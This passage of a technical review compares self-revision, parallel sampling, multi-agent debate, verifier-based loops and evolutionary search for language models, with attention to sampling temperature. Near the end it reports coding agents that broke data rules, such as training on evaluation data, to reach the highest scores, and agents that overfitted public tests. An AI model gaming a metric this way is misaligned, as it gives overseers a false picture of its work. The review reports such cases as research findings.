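| Vote of three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three answers, with the model choosing one | 52 | $0.176 |
| One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 | 57 | $0.103 |

A difference of two problems could easily be chance, since each method ran only once per problem. One of the loop's two extra successes corrected an answer, and the other replaced an empty output. The other model, Qwen3-Next, solved 31 problems without revision and 30 with it. At these prices, switching to a stronger model was better than sampling or revising with the cheaper one.

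Yang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the program couldn't discard a failed attempt and draw another, because the agent worked in several apps and its actions changed the accounts and files there. Revision did not help on these tasks either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its own progress after every two steps, compared with 78 without the reviews.

### Splitting a budget by difficulty

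A team can divide its compute between revising drafts and sampling new ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes an early test of such mixtures, using a model trained to revise its answers. At 128 outputs per question, the best ratio of successive revisions to parallel samples depended on the question's difficulty, and harder questions did best with a particular mixture of the two. Choosing the ratio by difficulty matched or beat the usual method of sampling many answers and picking the best, while using as little as a quarter of the compute.

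That saving may not carry over to an ordinary loop, because the model was specially trained to revise and a program has to estimate how hard a question is before it can choose a ratio. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) notes that work of this kind has left out the compute needed for that estimate. Some newer methods use difficulty for a different decision. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), for example, describes a way to divide samples among questions so that easy ones get few and unsolved ones get more.

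The fixed-point rule in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* avoids the estimate by stopping when the text stops changing. Bilal and colleagues found that simpler rules often worked as well. Stopping as soon as the final answer stayed the same, even if the wording changed, raised the OlympiadBench score by 2.2 points at the largest budget and left the MATH-500 score about the same. Because this rule leaves more compute for new samples, the gain is further evidence that the loop was revising too much.

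Reasoning models may need the same shift towards sampling. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares up to 40 successive revisions with ten parallel samples in two such models, QwQ and R1-Distill-32b. For the same number of tokens, parallel samples were much more likely than revisions to include at least one right answer. The program still has to identify that answer, and small models do this badly. When Mirzaei's 3B model chose among eight samples on MATH-500, it scored 52.0 percent, while a vote over the same samples scored 69.3 percent. With the 7B model, the gap was only 1.3 points, mostly because the model's choice usually agreed with the vote.

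In theory, successive attempts have an advantage when the program can score them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) derives different lower bounds on the number of samples needed by methods that draw them all at once and methods that evaluate each one before drawing the next. The result relies on a reward function that scores every answer, which a model criticising its own work doesn't have.

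### Carrying forward a summary

A loop can also keep the main ideas of an attempt without its full text. In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model works on a problem, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and discards the original reasoning. The next attempt sees only the problem and the summary. The summary preserves more of the earlier attempt than a new sample would, and it gives the model much less old text to copy than an ordinary revision does.

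Even without special training, the method used extra tokens more effectively than Self-Refine-style revision on mathematics problems. This comparison changes what the model sees but not its temperature, so it is not evidence about randomness. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to reason from summaries. Its accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 40 to nearly 70 percent when they increased the budget from 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens per problem. A summary can pass on a wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, the summary included the proposed answer, and the next attempt began by checking it.

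## Randomness and diversity in debate among models

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model, or several different models, each answer a question without seeing one another's work. Each debater then reads the others' answers and reasoning, which take the place of a critique, and revises its own answer. After one or more rounds of revision, a program takes a majority vote over the final answers. Some papers count the first answers as a round, but the round counts below include only revisions.

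Debate cannot work unless the debaters differ. If five copies of a model receive the same prompt and use repeatable greedy decoding, they all write the same answer. Each copy then reads only repeats of its own answer, so the five revisions are also identical. The team uses at least five times as much compute as one model but produces only one answer to vote on. The variety has to come from sampling, different models, or different roles in the prompts.

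### Different wording and different answers

Two solutions can differ in almost every sentence and still reach the same answer. A vote counts only the answers, and a debater has little reason to change its answer after reading a paraphrase of its own solution. Temperature affects the choice of each token, so it changes the wording directly, but it changes the answer only if some of the new wordings lead to a different conclusion.

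Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, counted the distinct answers among five samples from Qwen2.5-7B at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Distinct answers in five samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 72.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.45 | 75.3% |
| 1.2 | 1.42 | 73.3% |

Every question has at least one distinct answer, so an average of 1.18 distinct answers means all five samples agreed on at least 82 percent of the questions. At T = 1.0, they agreed on at least 55 percent.

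Zhu and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature does not make answers more diverse, but their table supports this only for the step from 1.0 to 1.2. Between 0.8 and 1.0, diversity and accuracy both rose. At high temperatures, Qwen often gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean, or in a different style, and it followed instructions less well. The comparison varies only the temperature, but it covers one model and has no error bars.

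To get more variety, they drew ten first answers at T = 1.0 and started the debate with five chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the average number of distinct answers from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions with at least one right first answer rose from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. The gain for Qwen is surprisingly large, because it would mean that about three quarters of the extra distinct answers were right even though ordinary sampling had missed them.

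Debates that started from these varied answers beat a vote among five outputs on six of eight test sets with Qwen and five of eight with Llama. On the full MMLU benchmark, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they scored about 2 points below the vote with both models. Each debate also used 30 outputs per question, six times as many as the vote.

In ordinary debates, the number of distinct starting answers was barely related to how much the debate helped. The correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. With 26,624 questions, even correlations this small are statistically significant, but they account for less than 1 percent of the variation.

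### Two temperatures in a team of ten

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether extra disagreement at the start persists through the debate. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question and then revised their answers over two rounds. Before each revision, every copy read the other nine answers, each with a shortened explanation and a confidence score. All ten copies ran at T = 0.4 in one version and T = 0.7 in the other.

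As a control, ten copies received nearly the same revision prompt, but each was shown only its own previous answers. The self-correction score in the table comes from a vote over their final answers. GSM-Hard consists of school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of difficult multiple-choice questions from five subjects. Agreement is the share of copies that gave the team's most common answer.

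| | GSM-Hard, T = 0.4 | GSM-Hard, T = 0.7 | MMLU-Hard, T = 0.4 | MMLU-Hard, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, first answers | 58.4% | 49.5% | 87.2% | 84.1% |
| Agreement, end of debate | 83.5% | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| Conformity | 73.4% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy, debate | 58.8% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy, self-correction | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |

On the mathematics problems in GSM-Hard, the higher temperature lowered initial agreement by 8.9 points, but the debate reduced that gap to 1.0 point. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Hard, the gap only fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points. The higher temperature did not significantly improve the debate's accuracy on either benchmark.

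Bertalanič and Fortuna define conformity as the probability that a copy replaces its own answer with the most common answer among its peers in the previous round, whether or not that answer is right. Their main figures may also count copies that already held the common answer, as two of their tables for other teams do. In another control, the copies read solutions to unrelated problems, and Qwen's conformity on the four-option questions was 25 percent, about what chance matches would produce. If the main figures also count all matches, they partly measure ordinary agreement, and the rise from 73.4 to 76.8 percent on GSM-Hard is weak evidence that copies switched to their peers' answer more often.

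Debate did no better than self-correction overall, although it used about three times as many tokens. It led only on MMLU-Hard at T = 0.7, by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.60). On GSM-Hard at T = 0.4, models that read solutions to unrelated problems scored 63.2 percent, significantly more than the 58.8 percent for debate.

Most of the improvement on GSM-Hard seems to have come from trying again. At T = 0.4, at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7 percent of the problems, but the team was right on 58.8 percent after the debate, so the copies must have found many right answers while revising. The first prompt limited the copies to four lines, which may have left easy mistakes for the later attempts to fix.

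Debate did better in a small test with a reasoning model. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, a team of Qwen3-8B copies scored 90 percent after debate, 87 percent after self-correction and 86 percent in a vote over its first answers. On GSM-Hard, debate scored lowest of the three, by less than 2 points.

### The argument that voting does the work

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. It represents a debater's leaning towards each possible answer as the number of balls of one colour in a bag. The debater gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the balls, and each answer it reads adds one ball of the matching colour.

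Suppose the bag contains S balls and the right answer has a share p of them. The debater reads n answers, C of which are right. Its new probability of answering correctly is

p′ = (pS + C) / (S + n)

If the answers it reads are right with average probability p, then C is np on average, and

E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. For example, a debater with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one has p = 0.6. Reading five right answers raises p to 0.8, while reading one right and four wrong lowers it to 0.4. On average, three of the five answers are right, which leaves p at 0.6.

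In this model, sampling affects which answers the debaters read, and therefore how a particular debate turns out, but it doesn't favour the right answer. Temperature can change the debaters' expected individual accuracy only by changing how they answer before they read each other's answers.

The vote can still become less accurate when the debaters' average accuracy stays the same. In the earlier voting example, five independent answers were each right 60 percent of the time, and their vote was right 68 percent of the time. If debate brings all five debaters to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time.

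Choi and colleagues used five copies of a model to compare debate with voting on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the answers.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The vote scored higher on average with both models, but Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76. Without that benchmark, the two methods are about tied, at 73.2 percent for the vote and 73.4 for debate, though debate used three times as many outputs.

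### Replies to the argument

The proof assumes that debaters only count answers and give each one the same weight, but real debaters also read the reasoning. If a sound argument persuades more debaters than a faulty one, accuracy should rise. Debaters can also find an answer that none of them had proposed, as Qwen did on GSM-Hard.

In practice, average accuracy sometimes changes. In the team of ten at T = 0.4, the Qwen copies corrected 18.8 percent of wrong answers on GSM-Hard and changed 6.9 percent of right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, average accuracy rises until it reaches about 73 percent. But self-correction did at least as well, so these rates don't show that reading other answers caused the improvement.

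Zhu and colleagues reply that debaters could give more weight to confident answers. Suppose the debater with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one reads three right answers with a confidence of 0.9 and two wrong ones with a confidence of 0.5. If each answer adds its confidence instead of a whole ball, the probability of a right answer becomes

(3 + 2.7) / (5 + 2.7 + 1.0) ≈ 0.66

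The expected value now rises if right answers tend to come with higher confidence. In ordinary models, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers may be too small to matter. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, Qwen's average stated confidence was 99.1 out of 100 for right first answers and 97.6 for wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models to state more accurate confidence scores and to use other debaters' scores. Even without the specially chosen first answers, these debaters beat a vote of five untrained copies on all eight test sets for Qwen, by 0.2 to 3.9 points, and on seven for Llama. Because the vote again had far fewer outputs, the result shows that trained debaters can use confidence, but not that debate is the best use of the extra computation.

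Choi and colleagues also tried to favour right answers by having each copy keep its answer whenever it matched the previous majority. With Qwen, this raised the average after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76.3 percent, still slightly below the 76.9 percent from the vote alone.

### Mixed temperatures, roles and models

A fairer test gives debate and voting the same number of outputs. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this test in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model each wrote a first answer and two revisions, at temperatures spread between 0.5 and 1.0. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The last row shows debates in which each copy had a different role.

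| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 91.2% | 87.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Debate | 91.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| Vote of nine | 90.6% | 91.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Debate with roles | 90.0% | 88.5% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four benchmarks. It tied with the vote on three and lost to it on CommonsenseQA. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote, because the debaters had to read one another's answers.

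These debates also contradict the claim that average accuracy stays the same. Debaters changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 percent. Debate improved individual answers, but voting over more independent answers helped at least as much. The practical case for voting therefore does not depend on the martingale proof.

Ferreira and colleagues compared voting over samples all drawn at T = 1.0 with voting over samples drawn at temperatures spread from 0.5 to 1.0. Spreading the temperatures lowered average accuracy by 0.11 to 0.41 points, depending on the number of samples, but none of these differences was significant. The spread also lowered the average temperature, so the test does not isolate the effect of mixing. The answers were independent, so it is unclear what mixed temperatures do when debaters read one another's work.

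Ferreira and colleagues used deliberately unusual styles of reasoning as debate roles, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and measured how different the role descriptions were in each model's internal representation. Three nearly identical roles lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with debate without roles. More distinct roles recovered 2.9 points on MMLU and did not lower accuracy further on the other two benchmarks.

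The harm therefore seems to come from giving small models an odd role at all. More distinct roles also did not change how much the first answers disagreed. Roles that suit the task might work better.

In 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4 percent on average and a vote over nine answers from the same three models scored 89.4, a difference of 1.04 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). A second set of problems gave a similar result. Debate in larger teams with four different models roughly tied with the vote. In one type of larger team, which included the weakest model twice, debate beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU.

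Mixing models helped debaters escape a wrong majority. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams made of copies of a single model. But mixing models also improved the vote, which had more independent answers to count.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found a larger exception, in which a team of five Llama and five Ministral copies scored 62.0 percent on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0 percent after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same team scored 48.0 percent after debate and 54.5 percent after self-correction. These results come from one run on 100 questions per benchmark, so they show that a mixed team can help on a particular task, but not how often it does.

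Long debates can also lose simply because the transcript grows every round and fills the space available for the prompt and the next answer. When Ferreira and colleagues tested debate against votes with the same spread of temperatures, some models returned nothing for this reason, and the scoring program counted the empty answers as wrong. This put debate 1.84 points behind voting. After they reran the affected cases with more room, the deficit was 0.06 points.

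### CIPHER and temperature without sampling

An older result seems to favour pairing a low-temperature debater with a high-temperature one. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, introduced CIPHER, a method in which models exchange lists of numbers instead of words. A language model represents every token internally as such a list, called an embedding. At each position, CIPHER passes on a weighted average of all the token embeddings:

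e = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ is its probability after the software applies the temperature. In the earlier three-token example, the top token's embedding has almost all the weight in the average at T = 0.2 but only 56 percent at T = 1.5. A higher temperature therefore passes on more information about the alternatives, but it adds no randomness, because the program never draws a token.

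Pham and colleagues searched for good pairs of temperatures in debates between two copies of LLaMA2-70B. CIPHER often did best when one debater had a low temperature, the other had a high one, and the final answer came from the low-temperature debater. Debates in ordinary text often did best with both temperatures below 1. Pham and colleagues suggest that a high temperature makes text debaters write nonsense, which can mislead a stronger partner.

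CIPHER scored 85.0 percent on arithmetic, compared with 81.1 for debate in text and 79.7 for a vote of five. On GSM8K, the scores were 66.0, 64.8 and 64.3. These gains suggest that debaters can benefit from different information about the same uncertainty, but they are not evidence for pairing a nearly greedy text debater with a highly random one.

### Keeping disagreement in the debate

The simplest safeguard is to collect every first answer before any debater sees the others' answers. If the debaters answered in turn, an early mistake could influence all the later answers. Independent first answers also let a developer take a vote before the debate and check whether the later rounds improve on it. In ten of Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent in the first round of revision, then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent for three more rounds.

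A program can also choose which answers to pass on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, explain why repeated answers add little. If N answers are equally reliable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 4 debaters | Effective number, 8 debaters | Limit with many debaters |
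|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large team is equivalent to at most two independent debaters. The formula applies to averages of unbiased estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes and does not account for a mistake that every copy tends to make. Choosing among answers changes which ones the debaters read, but it cannot make the original answers more independent.

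In Nguyen and colleagues' method, a separate model call reads all the answers and picks those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. It returns only the index numbers of those answers, so a program can pass on the original text unchanged. In one example, two debaters answer 117 and a third correctly answers 124. Ordinary debate keeps the majority's wrong answer, while this method brings the team to 124.

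With four copies, the method beat ordinary debate for all four models, by 2.1 to 9.7 points on average over six benchmarks. It also beat a vote of four by 1.1 to 5.9 points. The vote is a weak control because the debates used more outputs and Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate.

The method's prompt also includes the previous majority answer and an uncertainty score for each answer, which may explain some of the gain. With the smallest model on arithmetic, the selection step kept an average of 3.69 of four answers, yet accuracy rose from 63.7 percent in ordinary debate to 74.7 percent. Adding only the uncertainty scores gave 69.7 percent, and adding only the previous majority answer gave 68.0 percent. Selecting similar answers instead of conflicting ones, with both additions in place, also gave 68.0 percent. Disagreement therefore seems to help, but selection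 alone does not explain the full gain.

Showing each debater fewer answers can also preserve disagreement. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's team of ten model copies, agreement on MMLU-Hard at T = 0.4 ended at 81.6 percent when each copy read the answers of two random peers and 90.1 percent when it read all nine. At least one final answer was right on 83.0 percent of the questions with two peers and 74.3 percent with nine. The vote scored 60.7 percent in both cases, so having a right answer on more questions did not make the vote more accurate.

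## Agents that test revisions and keep the best

A vote can miss a right answer that one debater found, because counting answers doesn't show which one is right. For some tasks, a program can test the answers by running code, checking a proof or measuring a score.

A loop can use a test to decide which revisions to keep. In each round, the model proposes a revision and the program tests it. If the revision passes, or scores higher than the current draft, it becomes the new draft. Otherwise the program goes back to the current draft. Suppose a function takes 10 seconds to run and the model's revision takes 14. The program discards the revision, and the next round starts from the 10-second version.

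Testing revisions and keeping the best lets a loop use more randomness. If a loop accepts every revision, a higher temperature can spoil good drafts as well as fix bad ones. A reliable test lets the loop reject bad revisions, so they waste only the compute spent on writing and testing them.

### With a perfect test

If a test never makes a mistake, the loop never loses a right answer, so the keep rate is 1. The recursion for gains and losses then simplifies to a formula that Yang and colleagues derive in their 2025 paper:

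Aₜ = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ(1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the starting accuracy, Aₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, and f is the fix rate. Each round leaves a share 1 − f of the wrong answers unfixed. If A₀ is 0.4 and f is 0.2, the share of answers still wrong after five rounds is 0.8⁵ × 0.6, or about 0.20, so accuracy is about 0.80. Yang and colleagues also tested models with a perfect verifier, and accuracy rose quickly towards 100 percent.

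This formula depends only on the fix rate. Suppose a higher temperature raises the fix rate from 0.2 to 0.3 but lowers the keep rate of a loop that doesn't test its revisions from 0.90 to 0.75. Both loops start at 40 percent.

| | No test, 5 rounds | No test, ceiling | Perfect test, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 62% | 67% | 80% |
| Higher temperature | 54% | 55% | 90% |

The higher temperature is worse without the test and better with it.

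Like the recursion, the formula assumes that every wrong answer has a new chance of being corrected in each round. If greedy decoding is repeatable and the prompt contains only the task and the restored draft, the model would produce the same rejected revision again, so accuracy in the example would rise from 40 to 52 percent in the first round and then stop rising. Adding the rejected revision and its test results to the prompt gives the model new information, although models often repeat failed drafts even with exact feedback.

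Sampling can't solve tasks that are beyond the model's ability. Suppose accuracy starts at 40 percent, and the fix rate is 0.4 for half of the wrong answers and zero for the rest. The average fix rate is still 0.2, but accuracy is 68 percent after five rounds and can never pass 70.

### When the test makes mistakes

Suppose a share s of the proposed revisions is correct. If the test accepts a share a of the correct revisions and a share b of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted revisions that are correct is

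sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

The table uses a test that accepts 95 percent of correct revisions and 5 percent of wrong ones.

| Correct among proposals | Correct among accepted revisions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

If 100 of 1,000 proposals are correct, the test accepts 95 of them along with 45 wrong ones, so 68 percent of the accepted revisions are correct. If extra randomness lowers the share of correct proposals to 5 percent, only half of the accepted revisions are correct. More rounds don't solve this problem, because a loop that stops at the first revision to pass the test will eventually accept one, correct or not. Mirzaei cites a result by Stroebl and colleagues that resampling keeps helping only when the verifier is perfect.

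A better test would allow more randomness. If each revision also had to pass a second test with the same error rates but independent mistakes, the 50 percent would rise to 95 percent. Running the same tests twice usually wouldn't help, because a program that fails on a case the tests don't cover will pass them both times.

Keeping the highest score can also favour revisions that exploit a weakness in the task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve code that trains a model to predict flight delays. They scored each result by AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen delayed flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. In 10 of 312 runs, the final code broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a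 program that kept the best result would have chosen one that broke the rules. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

Revisions can also fit the particular test cases too closely. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored solutions to programming contest problems on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

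### Reflexion, code repair and outside feedback

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They concluded that self-correction works well on tasks with reliable feedback from outside the model. They found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself on general tasks when the only feedback comes from prompting it to review its own work.

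Their survey helps explain the mixed results for Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In the original programming and game experiments, the feedback came from running the code or playing the game. In some question-answering experiments, it came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one, which a real user would not have. Mirzaei tested Reflexion with neither kind of feedback, and the smallest model never tried again. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of randomness.

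Kamoi and colleagues cite studies in which models trying to repair programs without outside feedback either failed to improve them or made them worse. Test results give the model more information, but a team could also use the same compute to write and test new programs. Suppose a new program passes 30 percent of the time, a repair succeeds 20 percent of the time, and both use the same amount of compute. Three new programs give a 66 percent chance of success, while one program and two repairs give 55 percent. Repair is the better choice only if its success rate per unit of compute is higher. Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies had not compared self-correction with strong alternatives such as repeated sampling, so it was unclear whether self-correction was better.

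Later evidence mostly supports the survey. In Mirzaei's equal-cost tests on mathematics, all 18 comparisons involving a model that checked its own work favoured repeated sampling. But the survey's conclusion also depends on whether the model can act on reliable feedback. On the exact-length writing tasks, models that received an exact list of their remaining faults had success rates from 1.5 to 99.6 percent.

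### Temperature in coding agents

Greedy decoding can make a coding agent much worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two agent programs, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems reported on GitHub. The agent runs commands and edits files, and the benchmark's tests then check its final code. They ran each combination of model and program ten times with greedy decoding and ten times with the developer's recommended sampling settings. The table shows the average share of problems solved for three of these combinations.

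| Model and agent program | Greedy decoding | Recommended temperature |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 20.4% | 31.4% (T = 1.0) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 22.3% | 23.9% (T = 0.6) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.8% | 63.5% (T = 0.2) |

This experiment isolates the effect of sampling. The 11-point gain for DeepSWE-preview is far too large to be due to chance, while the gain for Qwen3-32B is only about two standard errors. Devstral-2's result is a weak test because T = 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute DeepSWE-preview's gain to exploration. Greedy decoding might instead have lowered the model's score by making it repeat itself, a problem Google warns about at low temperatures.

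Much higher temperatures can make an agent useless, depending on how the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested several cutoff rules on the same benchmark. Top-nσ keeps only tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. Raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation and the gaps between scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which tokens remain. Min-p keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, and P-less sets its cutoff from the chance that two random draws would produce the same token.

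The table shows the share of 50 problems that Qwen3.5-9B solved when it could take up to 500 steps.

| Cutoff rule | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p, 10 percent | 46% | 48% |
| P-less | 48% | 58% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 52% | 52% |

In a separate test on 100 problems at T = 2, the agent solved none with top-p and 51 with top-nσ. With top-p, its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. An acceptance step would not have helped, because there were no correct fixes to accept.

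The temperature setting alone doesn't show how random an agent is. In long pieces of writing, top-p kept a median of two tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. Top-nσ kept a median of one at both temperatures, so a typical step had only one possible token. An agent using top-nσ at T = 2 may be less random than one sampling without a cutoff at T = 1. When Roush and colleagues applied the cutoff before the temperature, min-p and P-less also stopped collapsing at high temperatures in their writing tests.

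With P-less, the same model's score on the 100 problems rose from 33 percent at T = 1 to 50 percent at T = 2. Some extra randomness among plausible tokens might help an agent, but one large rise among the many settings tested is not strong evidence.

In published comparisons between models, differences in results can come from temperature as well as from the model. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reports using temperature 0 for Anthropic's models and 1 for OpenAI's, because the OpenAI models did not accept 0.

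### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied between runs even with greedy decoding. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, agent program and sampling settings. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs typically diverged at token 5 when sampling at a temperature of 1 and at token 56 with greedy decoding. In one pair of greedy runs, Qwen3-32B had to change how a program steps through pages of results. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

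An agent that can test its results can benefit from differences between runs. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the problems in an average run with R2E-Gym. Over five runs, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. If every problem had the same 34.4 percent chance of being solved, it would have solved about 88 percent at least once and 0.5 percent every time. Some problems are therefore much harder than others, and repeated attempts help less than the average success rate would suggest. Choosing among the five runs could solve at most 52.9 percent of the problems, and reaching that limit would require a test that always identified a successful run when there was one.

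Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much keeping the best of several runs helped in their flight-delay task. They ran each of six combinations of agent program and model 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107 AUC, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Three runs of each were too few to rank two combinations reliably, since the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. But keeping the best of three rule-following results raised the score by a median of 0.0081 over a single run (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098).

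This gain depends on how widely the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of three runs is on average 0.85σ above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above it. Suppose a higher temperature raises σ from 0.010 to 0.015. With three runs, the wider spread adds about 0.004 to the best score, so the higher temperature improves the expected best score only if it lowers the average by less than that. With ten runs, it can lower the average by almost 0.008. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not vary temperature, and the differences they measured could be partly due to changes in the hosted models during the experiment.

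The agents' selected programs also did less well on new data, keeping only about a third of their improvement over the starting code on flights from the following year.

### Evolutionary program search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead of a single draft. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, selects some of the better-scoring programs, has a language model modify them, and scores the results. The best results become the starting points for more changes. A program with a middling score can stay in the population for several rounds and later lead to a better one.

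In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model added useful variety even though its ideas were generally worse. This is plausible because the acceptance step can discard the bad ideas. But the models differ in much more than randomness, so the result doesn't show that a higher temperature would have the same effect.

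Later systems add variety in other ways. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that a weighted random choice of which program to modify worked better than a purely random choice or hill climbing, which keeps only improvements. Rejecting programs nearly identical to earlier ones also helped. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which divides its search into separate populations, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. That comparison covers whole systems, so it can't show how much the separate populations contributed.

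These searches can still repeat earlier work. Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of four systems and found that about 30 percent of the lines of code added during a run exactly matched lines deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program.

The most common changes adjusted numerical settings, but changes that restructured a program, made it more efficient or added an outside library were more likely to raise its score. A higher temperature might therefore help little if it mostly produced new numbers for the same program, though Pelleriti and colleagues did not test this.

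### Accepting a worse draft on purpose

A loop that keeps only improvements can get stuck at a draft that no single revision improves, even if a much better one is two revisions away. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse draft to get past this point. If M is the current score and M′ is the lower score of the revision, the program accepts the revision with probability

exp((M′ − M) / Tₐ)

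The acceptance temperature Tₐ controls how readily the program keeps a worse draft. It is separate from the temperature T used to sample tokens. The program starts with a high Tₐ and lowers it over the rounds, so it accepts worse drafts less and less often.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) compared annealing with a loop that kept only improvements. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rules for classifying breast tumours, and the loops used a validation set of 114 cases to choose which rules to keep. The annealing temperature, Tₐ, started at 0.054 and fell by 30 percent each round. The formula gives these chances of accepting rules that misclassify one more case.

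| Round | Acceptance temperature | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.026 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 51% |
| 7 | 0.006 | 25% |

Over three runs each, the loop that kept only improvements averaged 95.9 percent on a separate test set, and annealing averaged 94.1 percent while taking twice as many rounds. The difference is only about two test cases. On a second task, tuning a prediction model, the average scores were 0.9314 and 0.9313, and annealing needed 28 evaluations instead of 13. The study varied the acceptance rule, not the sampling temperature, so it gives no evidence about how random the revisions should be.

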